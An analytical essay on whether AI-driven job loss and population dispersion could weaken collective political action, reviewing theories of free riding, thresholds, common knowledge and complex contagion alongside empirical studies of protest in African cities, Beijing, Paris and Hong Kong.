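# Geographic dispersion and the capacity for collective political action

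## The argument that scattered people cannot act together

In collective political action, people strike, march, petition, vote as a bloc or refuse to pay a tax in order to change the behaviour of those with power over them. Dispersion is the spreading of a population over more places, with fewer people within easy reach of one another. Much collective action has happened in cities and around workplaces, where many people with the same grievance are close together. Writers since the eighteenth century have inferred that the closeness itself matters, and that people who live and work far apart will struggle to defend their interests even when they agree on what those interests are.

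AI has given this old idea a new use. Many people live in cities because the jobs are there, and many know their colleagues better than their neighbours. If AI did most of the jobs, one reason for living in a city would go, and so would a daily occasion for meeting. Spelled out, the argument has six steps:

1. AI lowers labour demand, which is how much human work employers want to buy at a given wage.
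2. People no longer need to live near jobs or meet at work.
3. They scatter.
4. Scattered people coordinate less well. Coordination means getting many people to do the same thing at the same time, each knowing that the others will.
5. Online tools may make up for the lost nearness.
6. AI may run those tools, ranking, removing, writing or summarising the messages through which people find one another.

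The first four steps lead to a pessimistic conclusion, online tools are an objection to it, and AI control of those tools is a reply to the objection. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. People who no longer commute may stay put because of family, a hospital or a cheap lease. A scattered population may coordinate as well as ever if it never relied on people living near each other. AI may run a platform without anybody using it to hinder organisers. Even if each of the first four steps is likely, all four may be unlikely to hold together. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 percent.

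The argument assumes that demand for labour will fall, which is not certain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might gradually lose influence over society as AI improves, that the share of US national output paid to labour has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century, despite extensive automation. They still expect AI to be different. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work, but AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work, leaving less for people to move into. The labour share also measures income, not where people work, so it could hold steady while every office emptied. People might therefore stop meeting at work even if AI never reduced the demand for their labour.

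### Peasants, factories and citizens

In 1776, Adam Smith wrote that townspeople, "being collected into one place, can easily combine together", while country people, dispersed in distant places, cannot. Smith had in mind merchants and guilds, who combined to raise prices at everybody else's expense. The American economist Mancur Olson quotes the passage in *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry, and attributes part of the contrast to the poor transport and communications of Smith's day. Olson thought the rural disadvantage had become far smaller in developed countries but persisted in developing ones, where rural transport was poor and peasants generally had nobody to represent them.

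The most famous version is Marx's account of France in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852). Bonaparte was elected president in December 1848 and overthrew the parliamentary republic three years later. Marx argued that he represented the peasants who farmed their own small plots, the most numerous class in the country. They lived in similar conditions and had similar enemies, but each family grew nearly everything it consumed and so had little to do with the others. Poverty and poor communications isolated them further. Marx wrote that the nation's peasants added up "as potatoes in a sack form a sack of potatoes". In his view, they could not assert their interests in their own name because they lacked any national bond or political organisation, and they ended up with a representative who was also their master.

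Marx's account depends less on distance than its reputation suggests. The peasants he describes had neighbours, since a few score smallholdings made up a village, but they did not need to deal with each other to earn a living. Marx also acknowledges that peasants rose against the coup in half of France, which is awkward for his argument. He replies that the Bonapartes represented the conservative peasant, not the revolutionary one. That may be so, but it changes the question from whether peasants could act together to which of them wanted to. He adds that peasants in different localities had also risen under the republic, and that the authorities responded with sieges and executions. Repression may explain some of the inaction that Marx attributes to isolation in his potato comparison.

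*The Communist Manifesto* (1848), by Marx and Engels, describes how factories help to unite workers who start out as "an incoherent mass scattered over the whole country". Industry crowds them into large factories. Machinery wears away the differences between trades and pushes wages towards the same low level, so the workers' interests converge, and commercial crises make those wages unsteady. The workers form unions to defend their pay. Concentration is only one of several causes in this account, and it is not enough without railways and better communications, which put workers in different towns in touch and turn many local fights into a national one. Marx and Engels thus made an early form of the claim about online tools, but about the railway. They also conceded that competition between workers kept breaking up what the workers had built.

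Marx gives the bluntest statement of the argument in *Capital Volume One*, writing that spreading rural wage labourers over larger areas "breaks their power of resistance", while concentration raises that of town workers. The claim takes up one sentence in a discussion of farm machinery, and Marx does not support it by comparing rural and urban strikes. The same discussion describes machines replacing labourers in the English countryside while capitalist production collected the population in great centres. This is a caution for the AI version of the argument, which depends on lost work scattering people.

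By 2026 the argument had reappeared in a wider form in debates about AI and democracy. According to this argument, industrialisation gathered large numbers of workers into economically important organisations in cities, which made unions, protests and strikes more powerful. Over the same period states came to depend on ordinary people for taxes and soldiers. Citizens could therefore harm employers and the state in several ways by refusing to cooperate, and much of their political power came from this. On this view, deepfakes and bot accounts are a smaller worry than the prospect that rulers with capable AI would need fewer people to produce goods, watch the population and fight. This is a hypothesis about history, and scholars have no agreed theory of what caused democracy. It also combines the claim that workers gathered in cities could find one another with the claim that they could then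 stop something valuable, and the two need separate testing.

### Why a common interest is not enough

Marx and Engels assumed that workers with a common interest would eventually act on it once they were gathered. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that members of a large group will not necessarily act on a common interest, even if they are all rational and agree about the goal.

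Suppose, for example, that ten farmers want a tariff on imported grain, and every $100 one of them spends on lobbying raises the group's income by $500, shared equally. If all ten spend $100, the group's income rises by $5,000, and each farmer gains $400 after costs. If one farmer doesn't pay, the group's income rises by $4,500. That farmer gains $450, and the other nine gain $350 each after costs. Whatever the others do, each farmer is $50 better off not paying, because spending $100 brings that farmer only $50. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays, and each misses out on a gain of $400.

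With a million farmers, each would still gain $400 if everyone paid, but a farmer who contributes $100 would get back only a twentieth of a cent from that contribution. In general, let *c* be the cost of a contribution, *b* the gain it brings to the whole group and *n* the number of members. The group gains whenever *b* is larger than *c*, but the contributor gains only when *b/n* is larger than *c*, which in this example requires a group of fewer than five.

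Economists and political scientists call this the collective action problem. A group would gain if its members acted together, but each member gains more by leaving the effort to others. A member who does this is a free rider. The idea is older than Olson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces it through David Hume. Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, since each sees that the project will fail if either drops out, but that a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

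Olson thought a group could overcome this problem in two ways. It may be small enough for each member's share of the benefit to cover the cost, or it may have what he called selective incentives, which reward or penalize people according to whether they do their part. In the group of ten, a fine of more than $50 on any farmer who held back would make paying the better choice. Trade unions have used the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of employment, and the picket line. The unemployed can use neither, because they have no jobs to attach a condition to and, as Olson remarks, they do not naturally gather as employed people do at work.

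Olson's formula does not include distance, so it applies equally to a million people in one city and a million spread across a continent. This is why Olson thought Marx's theory of class inconsistent, since putting workers under one roof does not by itself give any one of them a reason to pay union dues. If nearness helps, it must do so by changing something that is in the formula. It may reduce the time, effort or money needed to take part, and it may make selective incentives easier to apply. Olson counts social pressure among these incentives, both in small groups and in large organisations made up of many small ones. In a factory, for example, pickets can stand at the gate, and workers have colleagues whose good opinion they may want to keep.

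Olson's conclusion was too strong as a forecast. According to Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, it soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", yet people plainly do contribute in the real world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a good deal of collective action among large numbers of people without close ties. It suggests that something may have changed their incentives, that they may have motives other than self-interest, or that they may misjudge where their interest lies. People overcome the obstacle Olson described often enough that the useful question is what helps them do so.

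### Coordination and leverage

Free riding differs from coordination, although they often occur together. In a pure coordination problem, nobody gains by staying out. Everyone wants to do what the others do, and they need only settle on what that is. For example, opponents of a government who would all gladly fill a square if enough others came need a date and a place they can trust the rest to have heard of. Announcing the date may be enough to bring them out, but it will not bring out free riders, who would rather stay at home and enjoy the results. Real crowds contain both kinds of people, and many decide by looking at how many others have already joined.

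Leverage, a group's ability to harm those in power by acting or by withholding something they need, is separate from its ability to organise. A few hundred crane operators who can close a country's main port have a lot of leverage. A million unemployed people in one city may be easy to assemble, and may fill the streets and block the roads, but they have no labour to withdraw. France's smallholders were in the opposite position. By Marx's account they could not organise, yet they were numerous enough for Bonaparte to build a regime on their support, and he decided how to use the political weight they gave him.

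People's ability to coordinate and the leverage they gain from it can fail for different reasons, and AI might damage either one alone. Kulveit and colleagues treat these as separate effects. In their discussion of the economy, unions lose leverage because employers can replace striking workers with AI. Elsewhere they suggest that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to coordinate. The remedies would also differ. Better meeting places or software might help people who cannot find one another, but would not restore leverage to workers whom nobody needs. Some writers argue that such people lose power wherever they live.

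### What counts as scattering

"People scatter" can describe several different changes, which three measures help to distinguish. Density is the number of people per unit of area. Urban share is the percentage of a country's people who live in towns and cities, and urban scale is the absolute number who do. These measures do not always move together. When families leave a city centre for its suburbs, the density around them falls while urban share and urban scale stay the same. If a country grows from 50 to 60 million people while its urban share drops from 80 to 70 percent, its urban population still rises from 40 to 42 million. The falling share is misleading if what matters for protest is how many people can reach the capital's main square in an afternoon, but it is a better guide than scale if what matters is how much of the nation lives beyond the reach of any organiser.

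None of these measures captures dispersion that happens without anyone moving. A worker who loses a job, or starts doing it from home, may keep the same flat on the same crowded street and still lose daily contact with a few hundred people who have the same employer and the same complaints. Losing the workplace could therefore weaken coordination even if nobody moved away, which skips a step in the six-step chain. This kind of dispersion also fits the old texts better than an empty countryside does, because Olson's unemployed may live in the middle of a city and Marx's peasants lived in villages.

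## How nearness lowers the cost of joint action

Joining a march takes time and may also mean paying a fare or losing a day's pay. People who live near the meeting point give up less to attend, and an organiser can visit more homes in an evening when they are close together. In Olson's terms, nearness lowers *c*, the cost of a contribution. A lower cost alone does little to reduce free riding in a large group. If one of the million farmers could make the same contribution for $1 instead of $100, the cost would still be two thousand times the farmer's return.

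Cheap travel matters more to people who already have a reason to go, such as anger, a sense of duty or the company of friends. Someone who values an afternoon's protest at $20 will take a $5 bus to it but not a $60 train.

In *Public disorder and transport networks in the Latin American Context*, Cartes and Davies (2021) simulated how transit affects riots. They adapted a model of the 2011 London riots to an imaginary city of 1.2 million people, with poor outskirts, a rich strip and two transit lines that cross in the centre. In the model, a shopping area attracts rioters if it has a lot of trade, is easy to reach and has few police per rioter. With the settings they chose, each extra grid square travelled on foot cuts an area's attraction by about 39 percent, while each square travelled on a fast transit line cuts it by about 10 percent. Without transit, rioters stayed near home, mostly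 in the poor outskirts. With fast transit, the unrest began where the lines crossed and spread outwards.

In Cartes and Davies's model, fast transit made gathering easier but reduced rioting. Unrest peaked at a fifth or less of its level without fast transit and lasted about an eighth as long, because the early crowd in the centre drew in police who then moved on to other districts. This result depends on generous assumptions that police have unlimited reinforcements and cross the city without losing time. If they do not, Cartes and Davies conclude, transit leads to larger and more extensive disorder. They also placed every target at a transit stop, which guaranteed some clustering there. In Santiago, Chile, about half of the events in the first four days of the 2019 riots did take place within a kilometre of a metro station, but shops and crowds also cluster around stations, so transit may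 not be the cause. The worst-affected spot was also where people in Santiago habitually gathered, whether to celebrate a football victory or to demand education reform, so people already knew where to go.

### Seeing how many others have joined

Outnumbered police can arrest few people, so it makes sense to wait until others have joined a protest. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others they must see taking part before they join. The threshold depends on what the person hopes to gain and fears to lose, so teachers without tenure probably have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

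Imagine a hundred people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of rioters they must see before joining in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, someone still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because one rioter isn't enough for anyone else. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

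In general, let *r* be the share of the crowd already taking part and *F(r)* the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. In the next round *F(r)* take part, and the process stops when *F(r) = r*. A small change in travel costs can therefore have a large effect on turnout. If a higher bus fare raised everyone's threshold by one, nobody in the original crowd would go first, and turnout would fall from 100 to zero. Few real crowds are arranged this way, but Granovetter found similar jumps when thresholds were normally distributed. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, about six people riot if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is just above.

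These results assume that everyone can see everyone else. Granovetter recognised that this is often false, and cited the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles, which consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. Splitting the original hundred people among ten towns of ten, where each person can see only their own town, shows what distance can do.

Suppose each town contains a mixture of thresholds. Town 0 has the people with thresholds 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, town 1 has those with 1, 11, 21 and so on, and the rest follow the same pattern. The person with threshold 0 acts, but the next person in that town will act only after ten others have. The other nine towns have nobody willing to go first, so one person acts in total instead of a hundred.

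If people are instead sorted so that town 0 has thresholds 0 to 9, town 1 has 10 to 19, and so on, all ten people in town 0 act and nobody elsewhere does. If every town receives a truthful, running national head count, all hundred people act whether the towns are mixed or sorted, because they can respond to the national total.

| What people can see | Number who act, mixed towns | Number who act, sorted towns |
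|---|---|---|
| Their own town | 1 | 10 |
| Their own town and the towns next to it, with the towns in a line from 0 to 9 | 2 | 20 |
| All ten towns | 100 | 100 |

The people in every row of the table are equally angry and brave. Dispersion reduces turnout here only because it hides them from each other, so better information can restore turnout without anyone moving. The middle row suggests that this information has to travel far, since seeing the next town only doubles a small head count. People also have to believe the count, which gives power to anyone who can falsify or hide it.

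The example assumes that people care about the number taking part, not the share. Granovetter points out that the two are mathematically the same in a crowd of a hundred, but the difference matters once the crowd is split. If a threshold of 30 means 30 percent of the people one can see, a single person in a town of ten counts as 10 percent. All ten people in town 0 then act whether the towns are mixed or sorted, and the other towns stay quiet because nobody in them will act first. Numbers probably matter more when the danger is arrest, since a district's police can detain only so many people, while shares may matter more when people fear what the neighbours will think.

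The benefit of living among similar people is also less clear than the table suggests. Sorting raised turnout from one to ten, but it also put everyone willing to start early in one town. Centola (2013) reports that in earlier studies moderate similarity between contacts helped cooperation spread, while too much could impede it by making people's networks less diverse. Chwe (1996), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, likewise found in a mathematical model that dispersing the people most inclined to act can help, but that too much dispersion can hurt.

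A large population also has more chances for collective action to start. Granovetter considered random crowds of 100 drawn from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. About 37 percent of such crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody willing to go second. More than half the crowds end with one rioter or none, even though the city as a whole has the right mixture of thresholds. If each gathering has a 10 percent chance of growing into a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten has a 35 percent chance. Ten towns with one gathering each would together have the same 35 percent chance, provided that each could assemble a crowd of the same size.

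### Knowing that others know

In Granovetter's square, people respond to what others have already done. Often, though, people must decide beforehand, so each needs to know what the others will do. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, gives the example of two colleagues separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to get off for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. Even if both hear the shout, neither can be sure that the other heard it. If one sees the other look up, the other may not know this and may stay on the bus, so the first still can't be sure. They need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

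People gathered in a square can hear a speech and see, with almost no extra effort, that everyone else is hearing it too. A leaflet delivered to every home might convey the same words, but each reader would have to guess how many others had read it. Chwe explains public ceremonies and rallies in this way, and suggests that this is why censors are usually hardest on public communication.

A small group can have common knowledge if its members are all friends with one another. Chwe describes four people, each willing to act if at least three of the four do, who can tell only their friends that they are willing. Suppose their friendships form a square, so that each has two friends who don't know each other. Everyone then knows of three willing people, counting themselves. But Ann, for example, cannot tell whether her friend Bob knows of a third, because she doesn't know his other friend. Nobody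 can rely on anyone else, so nobody acts. Now suppose three of them are all friends with one another, and the fourth is friends with only one of them. There are still four friendships, but each of the three friends knows that the other two also know of three willing people, so those three act.

Distance plays no part in this example. Three friends in different countries could form the triangle through a group chat, while living in the same block of flats would not be enough for three strangers to form it. Chwe says that a community is more like a neighbourhood, where a person's friends tend to know each other, than a city centre, where each person has many scattered acquaintances. On this view, density makes joint action easier only if neighbours become friends.

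Some evidence suggests that such ties matter. McAdam's study of the 1964 Freedom Summer, in which volunteers went to Mississippi to register Black voters, found that having a strong tie to another potential volunteer was associated with taking part, but having a weak tie was not. When McAdam and Paulsen (1993) also accounted for which organisations people belonged to, the effect of strong ties disappeared. Chwe suggests that strong ties and organisational membership may both indicate that a person belongs to a group in which everyone knows that the others want to go. That is plausible, but organisations' leaders, money and buses may also have helped people take part. Chwe points out that surveys could test his explanation by asking participants whether the friends who went with them knew each other.

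Common knowledge can also make possible a riot that would stall in Granovetter's model. In the crowd with no threshold of 1, everyone would still be willing to act if all the others did. If they all know this, and know that the others know it, they can start together, so nobody has to go second. This may be one reason Chwe concluded that bandwagon models exaggerate how fragile collective action is. But common knowledge within one small town doesn't help people who need more participants than the town has. In the ten-town example, someone waiting for 40 others gains nothing from knowing exactly what nine neighbours are willing to do.

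### Discontent that people hide

People differ in how readily they act, and some also lie about what they want. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification. In his model, people who publicly support the government or the opposition gain rewards, such as comradeship and protection, that increase with the number of people on that side. Supporting a side they privately dislike compromises their integrity. As long as the opposition looks small, many of its sympathisers will publicly support the government. If it appears to grow a little, those closest to switching join it, which makes it look larger and leads others to join.

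This could explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In spring 1978 Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. But these failed forecasts don't show whether the public had hidden its opinions for years, as Kuran believes, or changed them in a few months. It is hard to tell which without a record of what people thought in private.

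Kuran's model depends on how large people expect the opposition to be. It does not include distance, but nearness may matter because it changes that expectation. A crowd in the street is hard to ignore, whereas a thousand families who complain only at home may each conclude that they are alone. But nearness also makes conformity visible. Someone who walks past fifty loyal posters may overestimate the government's support, and close neighbours are well placed to inform on one another. People who live apart may speak more freely to the few they meet, but they have less idea of what everyone else thinks.

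Location also affects influence in Kuran's model, which gives some people's public positions more weight than others'. In his example, a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in an isolated region. This difference has more to do with influence than with coordination, since the opposition might still lose some influence if the lieutenant moved to the countryside, even if he kept in perfect touch with every friend.

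### Why one distant friend may not be enough

News can spread through a single contact, but a risky or unfamiliar act may not, because people want to see several friends try it first. Behaviour that spreads only when a person sees several contacts adopt it is called a complex contagion. Hearing about it repeatedly from one friend does not have the same effect as hearing about it from several. *Complex Contagions*, a research review by Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), gives several reasons why people might wait: they may doubt that the behaviour works, fear disapproval, or gain little from it until others join, as with the first fax machine.

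Suppose people stand in a circle, each knows the nearest two people on each side, and each will join a strike once two of their contacts have. If two neighbors begin, the next person along knows both of them and joins. The person after that knows the second and third strikers and joins too, and the strike spreads this way around the whole circle. If many of these friendships were replaced with ties to random people across the circle, news would travel faster because it could take shortcuts, but the strike might die out because the first two strikers would have scattered friends, most of whom would know only one of them.

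Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, concluded that complex contagions need wide bridges, meaning several overlapping ties between one group and the next. People who live near each other often have such ties, since a neighbour's friends are likely to be neighbours too. Centola and Macy suggest that this may partly explain why social movements so often spread from one place to the next. It would also mean that a dispersed population could stay in touch, hear all the news and still fail to act on it.

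The best evidence that Guilbeault and colleagues describe comes from farming rather than politics. Researchers in Malawi wanted farmers in 200 villages to adopt pit planting, a technique that can raise maize yields in dry areas. They chose whom to train first by using a model of complex contagion in some villages and local knowledge in others. After three years, pit planting had not spread at all in 45 percent of the villages where they relied on local knowledge. Villages where they used the model were 56 percent more likely to adopt it. Farmers who dig pits risk part of their harvest and strikers may risk their jobs, so strikers seem likely to be similarly cautious, but the trial did not test that.

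Other researchers dispute how much harm distant ties do. People do not follow thresholds exactly, and a few will join after seeing only one contact do so. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), which directly challenges the earlier result, finds that a little of this randomness is enough for long ties to speed up the spread.

If one friend's example is enough to persuade someone to join, organisers would do better to introduce people from different towns than to add another friendship within the same town. Whether one friend is enough probably depends on the risk. Many people will sign a petition because one friend did, but few will defy soldiers for that reason.

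*Complex contagions* (2022), a later book chapter, points out that large groups of friends on sites such as Facebook can form wide bridges even across long distances. On this account, scattered people need several contacts who also know one another, and living nearby is one common way to get them.

### Beijing, Paris and Hong Kong

The Beijing protests of 1989 grew from a few hundred students to millions of citizens. Many of the students lived in campus dormitories, where nearly everyone the marchers hoped to recruit could see a march pass the windows. Zhao (2001), drawing on interviews with people who launched the demonstrations, describes an "ecology-based" mobilisation, in which the physical setting of student life helped to bring people out. Zuo and Benford (1995) put more weight on the students' use of existing networks and on demands that resonated with ordinary people's experience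 and with Chinese traditions. The two accounts are compatible, since people who share a dormitory also form networks. The dormitories had been there in quieter years, so they cannot explain why the protests began in 1989, but at most help to explain why they grew so fast.

The French government's rebuilding of Paris under Baron Haussmann, between 1852 and 1868, dispersed many workers from the centre to newly annexed districts on the outskirts. In March 1871 the city's armed National Guard took control and declared the Commune, which the French army crushed in May. Gould (1995) argues in *Insurgent Identities* that class was central to the revolution of 1848, but that solidarity between neighbours was the decisive force in 1871. Workers who had left the centre could still organise because they had formed new communities where they settled.

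Gould also studied the ties between districts. Some Parisians served in National Guard battalions from districts other than their own. *Networks and mobilization*, a set of lecture slides on his 1991 article, reports that districts resisted the army more when many of their residents served in the battalions of highly committed districts. This looks like the kind of bridge that Centola and Macy describe, since many people linked the districts at once. However, Paris had only twenty districts, and those that shared battalions may have had other things in common. The Commune's defeat also shows that coordination is not always enough to win, since Parisians organised well enough to hold the city for two months but could not beat an army.

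An experiment can separate the effect of friends from the tendency of like-minded people to become friends. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) offered randomly chosen university students in Hong Kong money for a task that took them to an anti-authoritarian march, and varied how many students in the same year and subject received the offer. Students who received it were more likely to attend a later protest, but only if enough of their fellow students had received it too. This is good evidence that company helps keep people involved, but it does not show that companions have to live nearby, since the experiment did not vary where students lived.

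### When a large turnout keeps people at home

Olson's account of free riding suggests that people become less willing to act as more others do, which is the opposite of the assumption behind nearly everything so far. If a march will be huge anyway, one more person adds little and may as well stay at home.

Cantoni and colleagues (2019) told some students in Hong Kong how many others planned to attend a protest. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) report in *Free-Riding for Future* that students who came to expect a larger turnout became less likely to go. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues ran a similar experiment with adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. They first asked people whether they planned to join the local rally and how many of the other respondents they thought would. They then told a random two thirds of them what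 share of respondents in their city had said they would go or probably would (33 to 37 percent, depending on the city). Of the 1,510 people who completed all three surveys, 11 percent said in the last one that they had gone.

The information raised expected turnout by about 4 percentage points among people who had underestimated the others' plans, and lowered it by 5 to 6 points among those who had overestimated them. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout made a person 0.67 percentage points less likely to go. In an ordinary survey, high expectations would have seemed to encourage attendance, because people who expected a high turnout were slightly more likely to go. Enthusiasts probably both go to rallies and expect others to. The estimate is most reliable for small changes in belief, since the experiment produced no large ones, and it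 comes from a legal rally at which few people feared arrest.

If people behave like this, dispersion can increase turnout. Suppose that each of the hundred people in the earlier example will go only if they see fewer than 30 others going. If they can all see each other, 30 go and the other 70 leave it to them. If they are split evenly among ten towns and can see only people in their own town, nobody sees more than nine others going, so all hundred go. A truthful national head count, which saved the protest in the earlier example, would reduce turnout here to 30.

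Other evidence supports the usual assumption. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite Manacorda and Tesei (2020), who studied mobile phone coverage across Africa between 1998 and 2012. Phones helped mobilise people during economic downturns, and the pattern was consistent with people being more willing to protest when their neighbours did. González (2020) found that Chilean pupils in 2011 were more likely to skip school on days of national protest if others in their networks skipped it too.

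One possible explanation is that the studies asked about different people. The African and Chilean results concern neighbours and schoolmates, whereas the respondents in Germany were told about strangers who had answered the same survey. Friends who join a march offer company and may notice who is absent, while strangers only make the march larger. If this is right, people who live far apart could end up with the less helpful kind of information, because they might have a reliable national total but no friends who are going.

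The aim of the protest may also matter. In a theoretical model by Shadmehr (2021), people free ride on one another when a movement seeks modest change, but need one another when it seeks to overthrow the existing order. A climate rally will take place whether or not any particular person turns up. An uprising that attracts too few people may end with all of them in prison, so it matters a great deal how many others can be seen to join.

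## City size, density and protest in the data

Living close together can both help and hinder collective action, so theory alone doesn't show whether countries with big, crowded cities should see more protest. Researchers have compared countries and cities to find out which effects are stronger. Much of this work is on Africa, where cities have grown quickly and records of protest are unusually good.

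### Urban scale and urban share

Fox and Bell (2016), in *Urban Geography and Protest Mobilization in Africa*, counted the demonstrations, riots and strikes that two international news agencies reported in 46 African countries between 1990 and 2013. They estimated how the yearly number varied with the size of a country's urban population and with its share of the total population, adjusting for income, elections, democracy and press freedom. They also separated differences between countries from changes within each country over time.

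Countries with larger urban populations had more protests. Of two countries with the same urban share, the one with twice as many city-dwellers is estimated to have about 30 percent more protests a year. Each additional city of at least 300,000 people was associated with about 16 percent more protests. But protests were less frequent in countries where a larger percentage of people lived in towns, and they became less frequent within a country as that percentage rose. This was true of poor countries too, which contradicts an old worry that cities become prone to unrest when their populations grow faster than the economy.

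The finding on urban scale comes mostly from comparing countries, such as Nigeria and its smaller neighbours. When Fox and Bell followed each country from year to year, growth in the urban population had no clear effect on protest. It had a clear effect in a simpler model that added up protests over five years, but that model left out elections, democracy and press freedom.

Fox and Bell suggest several reasons why a more urban country might have fewer protests. Water and clinics are cheaper to provide to people who live close together, so city-dwellers may have less to complain about. They are also easier to watch. And when they make up much of the population, rulers have good reason to keep them happy. Harding (2010) found some support for this last idea in African opinion surveys. City-dwellers disliked ruling parties more than rural people did, but the gap was smaller in more urban countries.

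If rulers do buy off cities, the number of protests is a poor measure of how much power city-dwellers have. A government that fears unrest in the capital may keep bread cheap there and face few protests as a result. After people leave the cities, a fall in protests could mean that they have become weaker, but so could a rise, if the government has stopped subsidizing their bread.

Some researchers think protest depends on how much of the urban population lives in one place. Wallace (2013) found more urban unrest in countries where the largest city held a larger share of the urban population. In *Cities and Stability* (2014), a book on how dictatorships survive, Wallace argued that people spread over many cities or over the countryside find it harder to coordinate against a regime. Fox and Bell found no such effect of concentration in Africa after accounting for the size of the urban population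 and its share of the total population.

Their explanation uses two imaginary countries, each with five million city-dwellers. Half of them live in the largest city in the first country, and a quarter in the second. The first country will probably have more protests in its largest city, but the second has 1.25 million more people in other cities, who can protest there. The two countries may therefore have the same number of protests overall. The size of their biggest crowds might still differ, which a count of protests would not show.

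### More protests or more protest per person

A country with twice the urban population and 30 percent more protests has about 35 percent fewer protests per city resident. Larger urban populations therefore go with more protests, but not more per head. This does not show that people in those countries are less willing to protest, because a march of 200,000 and a picket of fifty each count as one protest. Larger populations may hold larger protests rather than proportionally more of them.

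Bekker (2022), in *Depends on how you count them*, points out that maps with a dot for every protest mostly show where people live. Bekker used a South African police database to place 89,000 protests in the country's 234 municipalities, then calculated protests and protesters per resident. On these measures, rural protest was proportionally high, and the municipalities most prone to protest were those with major industries and those where provincial governments sit. Neither result would be expected if crowding were the main cause. People may protest more in industrial and government centres because they have an employer or a government nearby to protest against.

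Rural protest is common elsewhere in Africa. Dorward (2024), in *The Urbanization of Conflict?*, matched riots and protests from 1997 to 2022 to a map of population density.

| Where the riots and protests took place | South of the Sahara | North Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Urban centres (at least 1,500 people per square kilometre) | 40.5% | 75% |
| Towns and city outskirts (300 to 1,499) | 22.5% | 15% |
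| Rural areas (fewer than 300) | 37% | 10% |

South of the Sahara, more than 80,000 of about 221,000 events took place in the countryside. Comparing rural people's share of protest with their share of the population also requires knowing how many people lived in rural and urban areas. Those numbers depend heavily on where the line between the two is drawn. With a cut-off of 300 people, some densely farmed land, such as in Rwanda, is classed as urban.

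Reporters are more likely to hear about a march in a city than one in a village, so the records make rural protest look rarer than it is. Dorward's data count each day of a protest as a separate event, whereas Fox and Bell counted a demonstration that ran from Monday to Friday as one event. African protests last longer in capitals and other urban areas, according to *What determines the duration of protest events*, so counting by day gives cities a larger share than counting by protest.

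Dorward also found that protests became more frequent over time in city centres, on the outskirts and in the countryside. The urban share of protests did not change significantly after adjusting for urbanisation, population, income and democracy. Within a country, as the urban share of the population rose, peaceful protests became more common in dense centres and less common in rural areas. Part of this shift is due to people moving to cities and protesting there instead.

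### Density, growth and walkable streets

A city can have a large population without being dense, but few studies measure density separately from size. Dorward and Hoelscher (2026) did so in *Urbanisation and the political demography of African cities*. They measured protest with surveys from 2011 to 2020 that asked people whether they had attended a demonstration or protest march in the past year. Using surveys avoids the bias in news reports and records individual participation instead of events.

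People in denser cities were, if anything, less likely to have protested. The odds were 15 to 18 percent lower for each step up on the study's rescaled measure of density, although in two of the three versions of the analysis the result was compatible with no difference. City size made no clear difference. The study covered only people in cities of at least 50,000, so these results don't compare cities with the countryside. Density was also only a background variable in a study about young populations, and the paper gives inconsistent sample sizes (18,433 and 11,831 people). The evidence is too weak to show that density discourages protest, but it doesn't support the idea that living in a denser city makes a person more likely to protest.

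The survey results and the protest counts are compatible, because a city of four million will have four times as many marchers as a city of one million if their residents are equally likely to march. Dorward and Fox (2022), in *Population pressure, political institutions, and protests*, compared the number of protests in different African cities and found that population size helped to explain the differences, as did population growth, the type of regime, the strength of civil society and the city's political importance.

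Their result on growth is disputed. One theory is that newcomers strain a city's housing, water and job market until people protest. Buhaug and Urdal (2013), in *An urbanization bomb?*, tested this on large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and found no sign that population growth led to more disorder. If anything, growing cities had less. Fox and Bell likewise found no increase in protest in African countries with faster urban population growth. Both pairs suggest that people may avoid moving to cities in turmoil, which would hide any tendency of growth to cause unrest.

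The effect may also be confined to part of the city. In *Conflict on the urban fringe*, Gizelis, Pickering and Urdal (2021) divided Africa into small squares and found that urban population growth between 1997 and 2010 was associated with more unrest on the outskirts. New arrivals often settle there before the area has pipes and paved roads. People who leave a city centre often go no further than its edge, so dispersion may give them more to protest about even as it moves them farther from the main square.

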